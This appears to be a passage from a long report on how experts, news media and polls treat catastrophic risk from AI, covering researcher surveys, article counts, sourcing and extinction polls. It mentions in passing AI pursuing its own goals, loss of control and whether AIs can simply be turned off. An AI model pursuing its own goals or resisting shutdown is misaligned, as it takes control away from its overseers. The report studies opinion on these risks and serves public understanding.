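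The respondents who were least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Field asked about scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew the concept, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. If so, making safety research better known within AI could make people in the field more concerned. But the link is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means familiarity explains only about 5% of the variation. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Safety researchers, who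 know the terms from their work, made up about 9% of the sample and account for some of the pattern. Field found most of these safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded his survey, and he acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

Among his respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They may think the danger deserves attention, but less than it gets.

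In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, these figures could be off by nearly ten percentage points. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took it as a sign that unease is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners. AI Impacts' results suggest that unease has extended beyond that group for about a decade.

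Specialists in AI risk have given estimates too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies, and 46% listed AI pursuing its own goals among their areas of expertise. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, what appears to be the same panel gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless there are more safeguards. That matches the AI Impacts median, but catastrophic harm here meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count.

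### Whether the public knows who they are

No published poll seems to have asked whether people can name or recognise an AI safety researcher or organisation. A pollster could easily test recognition by showing people a list with Geoffrey Hinton, a few safety researchers, the Center for AI Safety and some invented names, and asking which they had heard of. Including invented names would show how many people claim to recognise names they don't know. Probably very few members of the public could name a safety researcher, since even Hinton was largely unknown outside AI until 2023, and a third of the experts in Field's sample hardly knew AI safety's central problem.

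The people giving the warnings have changed, however. Earlier open letters relied mainly on eminent scientists and celebrities, with some company staff among them. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The number happens to match McAleese's count of the whole safety field, but the two groups can't overlap much, because a year earlier he had found only about 110 safety staff at the four big companies on his list. Unless those teams had grown tenfold, most of the signatories were people who build AI or work alongside those who do. The letter made it harder for outsiders to believe that the engineers closest to the technology were calm, though it did little to make safety researchers themselves better known.

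Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is a similar case. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so he was not a safety researcher in the sense used here. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published two days after he resigned, shows the post with 24.1 million views and 119,000 likes. Fewer people than that read the post, because some viewed it more than once and many scrolled past it. But probably few AI safety papers have reached a hundredth as many people.

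His post also drew attention to colleagues who do work on safety. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) noted that the week's argument had caught many non-experts' attention. The summary above the article attributed the warnings to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", and readers are unlikely to notice that this label fits Hubinger but not Coxon.

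The non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that the twelve are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Viewers who took them as typical of the companies' staff would overestimate how worried AI researchers are, since the median in AI Impacts' much larger sample was 10%. Discussing whether such warnings are marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers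 to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

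## What news coverage says about AI risk and whom it quotes

### How much of the news is about catastrophe

Only a small share of AI news concerns catastrophe, at least in outlets that are free to read. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the broadest count in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathering 42,853 English-language articles that 168 news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that reported actual or possible harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort the summaries into categories they had drawn up.

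Of the 42,853 articles in the collection, 16,312 reported harm. Of those, 7.24% mentioned existential risk, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and election misinformation, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. An article could count in several categories. The roughly 1,180 articles that mentioned existential risk made up less than 3% of the collection.

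In this study, "existential risk" covers human extinction, AI that works against human interests, and loss of control that leads to war or the use of nuclear weapons. It leaves out some of the worst kinds of misuse, such as a chatbot explaining how to build a biological weapon. The study puts stories about that under "content safety", along with hate speech and child abuse images, and the category appeared in only 8.29% of the articles. Because catastrophic risks are split between these two categories, the study has no single figure for them.

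GPT-4o also made mistakes. Two of the researchers had sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, and the model put about 15% of these in a plainly wrong category. The researchers reported results only for categories in which it had found at least 70% of the relevant summaries. If it missed 30% of the mentions of existential risk and counted none wrongly, the true share would be about 10%. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading about three quarters of the articles on their list, so the count probably covers few newspapers that charge for access.

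The choice of categories can change the result more than the model's mistakes do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied a different scheme to 12,385 articles about harm from six countries over the same period. In the United States, 20% of the articles came under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This category includes ordinary malfunctions as well as loss of control, so 20% is not the share of articles about loss of control. In this category, left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI annihilating humankind. The 7.24% figure is a better guide to coverage of extinction, even though GPT-4o agreed more closely with the human coders in the six-country study.

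Counts of headlines produce larger numbers. In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 headlines about AI from British news outlets between 1 January and 30 May 2023 and sorted them by theme. The largest group, 37%, warned of "impending danger". That group included a headline about robots taking people's jobs and another about Elon Musk warning of annihilation, so the share about extinction must be smaller. Headline writers also choose the most striking part of a story, and these were months of unusual excitement about AI. Data collection ended on the day the extinction statement came out, so the study missed nearly all the reaction to it.

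Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with those from the six months after it. The 5,846 articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in the United States, Britain and India. They used software to label each sentence about AI by the kinds of situation its words evoke, so a sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated images was labelled as a warning. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other labels.

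Two people then read 400 of the sentences with danger labels. About a third of these sentences presented AI as the source of the danger before the launch, and about two thirds did afterwards. (In the others, AI might be neutral or even protect people.) Much of the increase came from particular abuses such as fraud, but broad or unspecified threats also rose, from about 15% of the sentences to about 29%. Readers could take an unexplained phrase like "the dangers of AI" to mean extinction, unemployment or fake videos, and coders can't tell which the journalist meant.

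Two content analyses suggest that much of the coverage is about the present. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading American daily newspapers were generally cautious and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, studied 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about language models in health between December 2022 and December 2024. Most were positive, and the tone became more positive over time. The risks they mentioned were usually about wrong information. Someone who follows AI mainly through health stories would rarely see a warning of catastrophe. No published count seems to cover the incidents and warnings of summer and autumn 2026, which may well have raised the share of stories about loss of control.

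### How much coverage there is, and when it rises

AI now gets far more coverage than climate change. Simon, in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that about 10% of stories mentioned AI and about 2% mentioned climate change. If existential risk still appeared in just under 3% of AI stories, as it did in the global study, about three in every thousand stories would mention it, roughly a seventh as many as mention climate change. This estimate is crude because it combines different outlets and years, but it shows that AI can get heavy coverage while AI catastrophe remains a minor subject.

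Most earlier studies date the first big increase in AI coverage to between 2014 and 2016, according to Ryazanov and colleagues. That fits the first warnings from Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, but AI was also improving quickly in those years, so the timing can't show whether the warnings or the progress attracted journalists.

ChatGPT's launch had a much more obvious effect. On the 18 sites that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, the average number of AI articles rose more than sixfold, from 132 per month before the launch to 842 per month after it. They report a tenfold rise in their abstract, which these averages don't support. They collected the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller.

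Articles about AI with some language of danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377 in early 2023, mostly because there were more articles about AI. If the share with such language had stayed at its old level, there would still have been about 317 a month. So roughly four fifths of the increase came from the greater number of AI stories, and only a fifth from the change in what they contained.

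Within that period, coverage rose further as prominent people spoke out. Roe and Perkins found five times as many British headlines in May 2023 as in January, and the number peaked in May for six of their seven groups of newspapers. Hinton left Google and Sam Altman testified before Congress that month. Cision (2023), a company that sells media monitoring to public relations departments, charted AI coverage from October 2022 to July 2023 and concluded that Altman and Hinton drove major spikes.

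Cision labelled twelve events on its chart, including the pause letter and the extinction statement, but also the release of GPT-4, a lawsuit against OpenAI and remarks by the film director James Cameron. Because it counted every kind of AI story, a peak in the week Hinton resigned may not consist of stories about his warnings. A better test would count only stories about catastrophe each week and check whether they increase after warnings but not after product launches. None of these studies did that, so it is unclear how long a warning stays in the news.

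### Whom journalists quote

Journalists have long relied on technology companies for their AI stories. In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, examined how British outlets covered AI. Its *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that a third of the articles drew on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as drew on academics and six times as many as drew on government. Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles. Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

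The academics who do appear are a narrow group. Women made up only 6% of the AI scholars in a sample analysed for the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Expert, or Industry Experts?* (2019). Ryazanov and colleagues, summarising the same research, report that the ten most cited scholars received about 70% of the attention in American and British news over three decades. They also cite a study of 3,098 articles, of which one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200. A safety researcher's visibility may therefore depend on whether a few journalists know to contact her.

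In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) looked at who appeared in a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper tended to call people from companies simply "experts" and to present academics and non-profit leaders as sceptics or contrarians. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The 67% can't be compared directly with the Reuters Institute's 33%, because the two studies covered different newspapers and counted sources differently.

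None of these studies has a separate category for AI safety researchers. An alignment researcher at Anthropic would count as industry, as would a sales director at Microsoft. An alignment researcher at Berkeley would count as an academic, as would a professor who doesn't believe AI could cause extinction. Staff at the Center for AI Safety would presumably count as civil society, so staff of such groups can make up at most 3.5% of the people in Barakat's sample of articles. It is otherwise impossible to tell from these figures whether safety researchers are becoming more visible in the news.

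Company sources do not always reassure readers. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, so quoting more executives could mean printing more warnings. But *Disappointment or hype?* found that coverage is more positive when developers or vendors are the only people discussing their own tools. An executive's effect on readers therefore probably depends on whether the story is about a product or the future of the industry.

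### Too much alarm or too little

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book about how journalists turned against the big technology companies, thinks the press has spread "mass hysteria" about AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she complains that journalists repeat warnings of extinction without explaining where they come from. She traces the warnings to effective altruism, which tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and to the overlapping rationalist community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. She wants reporters to name the movements' main funders, such as the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* claims that existential risk gets most of the attention.

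The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to the alarm for a different reason. They see talk of all-powerful future machines as hype that makes companies' products sound more capable than they are and draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as worker exploitation and discrimination. Weiss-Blatt mainly blames campaigners and their donors, whereas Bender and Gebru also blame the companies.

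The opposite complaint is that the press doesn't take the warnings seriously enough. On the day of the extinction statement, CNN (2023) wrote that news organisations had broadly treated it as "just another headline". On this view, when the people who build a technology say it might kill everyone, news organisations should cover the warning for more than a few days.

The claim that existential risk gets most of the attention is wrong if attention means the number of articles. It appeared in 7.24% of the articles about harm, far behind economic risks, which appeared in about 25%. Readers might still spend more of their time on it. Weiss-Blatt cites a *Guardian* journalist who said that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Suppose every article that mentions existential risk gets five times as many readers as other articles about AI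 harm. Then it would account for 28% of the reading:

(0.0724 × 5) / (0.0724 × 5 + 0.9276) = 0.28

That is still a minority, and the assumption is generous because it extends one journalist's comparison of two articles to thousands of others. But the calculation shows how extinction could seem to be everywhere in 2023 while taking up little of the coverage.

Weiss-Blatt's complaint about missing context is harder to assess, because none of the studies recorded whether journalists mentioned a source's funders or affiliations. It is reasonable to expect journalists to mention them, although knowing who funds a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. A reader of a story about the pause letter would want to know that Musk both signed it and funded the institute behind it. By the same standard, journalists should disclose when a source who dismisses the danger works for or invests in an AI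 company.

There is good evidence that companies influence coverage, but less evidence that they do so through fear. Their influence is clearest in stories about products and in the choice of sources. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that these newspapers did not systematically hype AI, though all three commonly compared it to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. The newspapers also tended to present AI's arrival as unavoidable. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of Big Tech, and that the newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist how companies develop and introduce AI.

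That is a better explanation of how news might help the companies than the idea that extinction stories sell software. A frightening story could make a product sound impressive, but it could also lead readers to demand that the government restrict the product. A count of articles can't show which effect occurs, because that would require evidence about how readers react.

The small share of coverage is consistent with CNN's complaint, but does not prove that the share is too small. Whether people find 3% of AI stories too little or too much will depend on how likely they think human extinction is, and surveys show that AI researchers disagree about that.

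False balance means giving equal weight to two views when the evidence strongly favours one. In 2014 the BBC set a calmer view beside Hawking's warning about AI. Whether that was false balance depends on how far experts agreed, and they don't agree about the risk of human extinction from AI. Quoting one worried and one unworried researcher could therefore be fair, but it would mislead if the journalist suggested that only eccentrics were worried, or that nearly everyone was. None of these studies counted how often journalists suggest either.

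Weiss-Blatt's complaint about frightening headlines and safety researchers' complaint about the lack of follow-up may describe the same habit. In 2023 the Columbia Journalism Review blamed "breathless" AI coverage on falling advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need to attract visitors from search engines. Under those pressures, an editor has a reason to print a terrifying headline and little money to pay someone to investigate whether it is true.

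The extinction statement also gave journalists little to investigate for a follow-up story, because it contained so little detail. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told *The New York Times* that the statement's organisers had not wanted to offer a menu of 30 possible interventions.

### Why a match with opinion doesn't prove influence

AI coverage and public concern could rise together because the same events drive both, as may have happened with McCombs and Shaw's voters and editors. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the number of AI articles followed much the same course as Google searches, with both rising clearly around the end of November 2022. News stories may have prompted some of the searches, but ChatGPT came out that week and people could try it for themselves. A teacher could have become worried when a pupil handed in an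 essay written by ChatGPT, without reading about it in the news, and her newspaper would have covered ChatGPT whether or not she was worried.

Readers can also influence what editors publish. Outlets can see which stories people open, and alarming ones do well. In February 2023 *The New York Times* published a disturbing conversation between its reporter Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. According to Freethink, Microsoft's chief technology officer later called it one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. If results like that lead editors to commission more such stories, public concern is causing coverage as well as resulting from it.

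Comparing the readers of different outlets doesn't show whether coverage causes concern. In the global study by Allaham and colleagues, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. If a poll found that readers of the right-leaning outlets were more afraid of extinction, the coverage might be responsible, or those readers may have already distrusted technology companies and picked outlets that share their distrust.

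None of these content analyses measured what readers believed, so they could not separate these explanations. Ryazanov and colleagues did not claim to have shown that ChatGPT's release caused the changes in journalists' language. Interviewing the same people before and after a major warning would help, especially if researchers also recorded which stories they had read. But people who were already becoming interested in AI would still be more likely to read about the warning. A field experiment could avoid that problem if local newspapers agreed to run a story about AI catastrophe in randomly chosen weeks, and researchers compared how worried people in each area were before and after it appeared.

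## What polls measure, and where AI ranks among feared threats

### Four polls on extinction

In 2026, four polls of Americans on whether AI might wipe out humanity gave results ranging from 27% to 73%. The highest figure, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), measured concern that AI could threaten human survival. In a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of extinction in a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. The lowest figure comes from a poll by the magazine The Argument, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

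| Poll | Sample | What people judged | Answers in the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned (38%), somewhat concerned (35%) | 73% |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain (17%), significant (20%), moderate (26%) | 63% |
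| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults (about half of them for some questions) | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

The three autumn polls differ less in their strongest answers than in their totals. In one, 38% were very concerned; in another, 37% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk; and in the third, 33% saw a high risk. Most of the gap between the totals comes from people who chose "somewhat concerned" or "moderate". The strongest answers don't all mean the same thing, so the close match may be partly coincidence.

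The Argument got a lower figure, but it polled voters before the summer's incidents, and "likely" sets a higher bar than "risk". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could call that a high risk and still think extinction unlikely.

"Moderate" is harder to interpret. One person might call a 5% chance of everyone dying moderate because the stakes are so high, while another might call it very low because it is only one in twenty. Headlines then omit the qualification. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day," though a person who chose "moderate" may not be afraid at all.

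### What "concerned" means

In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out that people could take this question to be about at least three things: how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million might still answer "very concerned" because extinction would be so bad.

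Later that month the organisation surveyed 2,444 Americans and asked about worry and probability separately. When asked how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society, about 72% said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. This question covered every kind of harm, including job losses, so the share who regularly worried about extinction was probably smaller.

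It also estimated that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for within 50 years. When YouGov asked about likelihood without a time limit, 44% called extinction at least somewhat likely.

The comparison between 10 and 50 years is more informative because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. Extending the period more than doubled the share. The drop from YouGov's 44% to 22% has several possible causes. Someone who called extinction "somewhat likely" for YouGov might have chosen "slightly likely" on Rethink Priorities' scale and so not been counted in the 22%. The two organisations also recruited respondents differently. The result therefore depends heavily on question design, but the replication can't show how much each change contributed.

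It also doesn't prove that the lower figures are accurate. People might understate their fears to avoid looking unhinged, or overstate them to avoid looking naive. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked people to guess what share of Americans would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both higher than the 9% who said so themselves. Some respondents may have been hiding a fear that they attributed to others, which would be consistent with Yudkowsky's argument about embarrassment, or they may just be bad at guessing what other people think.

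People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried about it more, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that people find losing a job easier to imagine than the end of humanity. A rise in general worry about AI would therefore be poor evidence that warnings of extinction had reached people.

The best-known American measure of unease about AI, from Pew Research Center (2026), asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, and doesn't mention catastrophe. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. None of these three answers lets people say they are indifferent. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 Americans choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose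 "concerned".

### How easy it is to agree

In YouGov's April 2023 poll of 1,000 people, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race when asked early on, before YouGov had mentioned any cause. Later, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned that humanity will end. YouGov called the inconsistency an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific story more probable than the general claim that includes it. Naming a cause raises the number of people who say they are concerned because it gives them something to picture.

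The same thing may have happened in early 2026, when 41% of 2,177 Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A larger share had said so about AI alone in 2023, though opinion could have changed in between.

People also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 25% said it was at least somewhat likely that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes on the list. The Argument's figure for AI, 27%, is barely higher than the one for aliens. The two polls used different questions, so the similar figures don't show that people take both threats equally seriously. Still, some of the people who call AI extinction likely would probably say the same of almost any disaster a pollster named.

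Campaign groups often ask questions that are easy to agree with. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether "AI could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Of 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Almost any tool could be used dangerously, so it would be odd to say no. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, found in 2025 that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards." Because of that condition, even people who expect excellent safeguards can agree.

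Some changes in wording have little effect on a poll's results. YouGov ran its smaller 2023 poll in response to criticism that its first one, of 20,810 people, had primed respondents. In the first poll, people read about "profound risks to society and humanity" before they reached the question on extinction. In the second, YouGov moved that passage later in the survey, let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, and listed AI alongside eight other causes. The share who were concerned stayed at 46%.

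YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with a mention of the technology leaders' open letter, and 60% with the critics' reply added. These differences could be due to chance, since only about 330 people saw each version. Rethink Priorities found 51% support, with 20% neutral.

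The answers a poll offers seem to matter more than the surrounding text. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, so almost nobody was undecided. Three weeks earlier, Reuters and Ipsos had found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact and only 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. About half of the 1,277 respondents were unsure or didn't answer. People without a firm view will often pick a side if a pollster offers only two.

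Support for stopping AI development varies in the same way. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reports that very few want to stop AI completely. Many people who choose a pause when given only two options may want something milder.

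Poll results on competition with China also seem to conflict. In the Reuters poll, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world. CBS found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. The same person could hold both views if she wants the United States to stay ahead but would put safety first if she had to choose.

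### AI among other threats

Asking people to compare threats avoids some of these problems, because agreeing with everything no longer helps. AI usually comes out in the middle or near the bottom. YouGov's nine causes in 2023 ranked as follows by the share of Americans at least somewhat concerned:

| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
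| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

AI ranked fifth by concern but only seventh by likelihood. The two measures can differ widely. For example, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because believers are less afraid of an end that God has chosen.

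AI's share shrinks as polls limit people to fewer choices. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, the lowest share of the five specific threats listed. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 Americans choose up to three causes. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), a meteor or asteroid (22%) and robots or AI (16%). Volcanoes and tsunamis came next at 15%, a gap well within the margin of error. Only 2% chose an alien invasion, so most people who call aliens a likely cause when asked about them directly evidently don't consider them a leading one.

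Lists can also miss concern about AI. Someone who sees a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction would leave it out if they thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were each more dangerous. The categories also overlap, because someone could use AI to design a pandemic virus. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS also found more worry about misuse than about AI acting on its own. Someone whose main fear is misuse might reasonably tick "pandemic" or "nuclear war" and leave AI out.

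These rankings predate the incidents and warnings of 2026, and there seems to be no later ranking of extinction causes. The nearest equivalent is ABC's October poll, which compared extinction with other risks from AI. In that poll, 33% of respondents saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% for greater economic inequality.

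AI entered the top ten for the first time in the 2026 edition of Chapman University's regular survey of what Americans fear. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh. Corrupt government officials came first, as usual, and another world war second. Chapman collected the answers in spring, so they can't reflect the summer's incidents. AI's place in the top ten is good evidence that Americans fear what it will do to their institutions, but not that they fear it will cause human extinction.

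### What people vote on

Concern affects elections only if people rank the issue high enough to change their vote. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues, or roughly one in fourteen of the 27% who thought extinction likely. Another 4% or so of voters put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, or about one in eighteen of the remaining 73%. Rounding could account for the difference. Thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading issue.

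The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far, because someone whose top two issues are prices and healthcare might have put AI third. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares this to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Polls had shown that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. Another possibility is that many voters see no candidate who would do anything about AI. In ABC's poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle it.

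If Jain is right, a prominent warning may raise the number of people who call extinction likely without changing how they vote. Agenda-setting theory predicts that the warning would also raise AI among their priorities. The 6% figure predates the summer's incidents, so it can serve only as a baseline for testing that prediction.

Data centres, the large groups of computers that run AI systems, were the AI issue that most clearly mattered to voters before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. ABC called them a key issue. 66% of Americans opposed building new ones, and 72% opposed one in their own community, including 58% of Republicans. Reuters reported that noise from data centres was angering neighbours and putting pressure on politicians. Politico saw signs of a "tech-skeptical realignment of American politics", but its evidence was people's opinions of AI, which can't show how much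 AI matters to them when they vote.

No published poll seems to have measured how many people would choose a candidate because of extinction risk from AI. People who vote against a data centre may be concerned about noise, water or their electricity bills instead. Pollsters could separate these motives by asking people who name AI as a top issue to explain their concerns in their own words.

### Differences between countries

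Public First put Politico's questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. In each country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, while 22% to 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent (IRTAFAX, 2026). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that the share who saw at least a moderate risk approached two thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada.

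Americans differed from the others mainly in how many gave the most extreme answer. While 17% of them thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the average across the six countries was 12%, which implies about 11% in the other five. Support for a pause varied even less, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Small differences between countries may also come from translation, because the words for "moderate" in French, German and Spanish may not suggest the same degree of danger.

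Views of AI's present effects differ more. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. Yet the French were about as likely as Americans to see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

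The nine-country survey came before the September warnings and Politico's came during them, so the two are not perfectly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that people can fear what AI may become without thinking it is harmful now. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, called Politico's results a classic technology panic, in which people have heard frightening stories about AI's future but most have not yet felt its benefits. In every country except Spain, a third or more of respondents had rarely or never used AI. Chilson expects the fear to fade as people gain experience with it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, however, 63% of Americans who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age probably explains part of that gap, since people under 30 were twice as likely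 as those over 65 to be concerned.

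## Polls before and after the warnings of 2023 and 2026

Wording can move a poll result by twenty points or more, so only a question asked in the same words at different dates can show whether people have become more worried. Few such questions exist for AI. The statistics website Our World in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover only one point in time. Among the few sources on trends, it lists two recurring YouGov surveys, one about job fears and one about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. YouGov has also repeated two questions about human extinction, one in Britain and one in the United States, though at irregular intervals.

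### Britain in 2023

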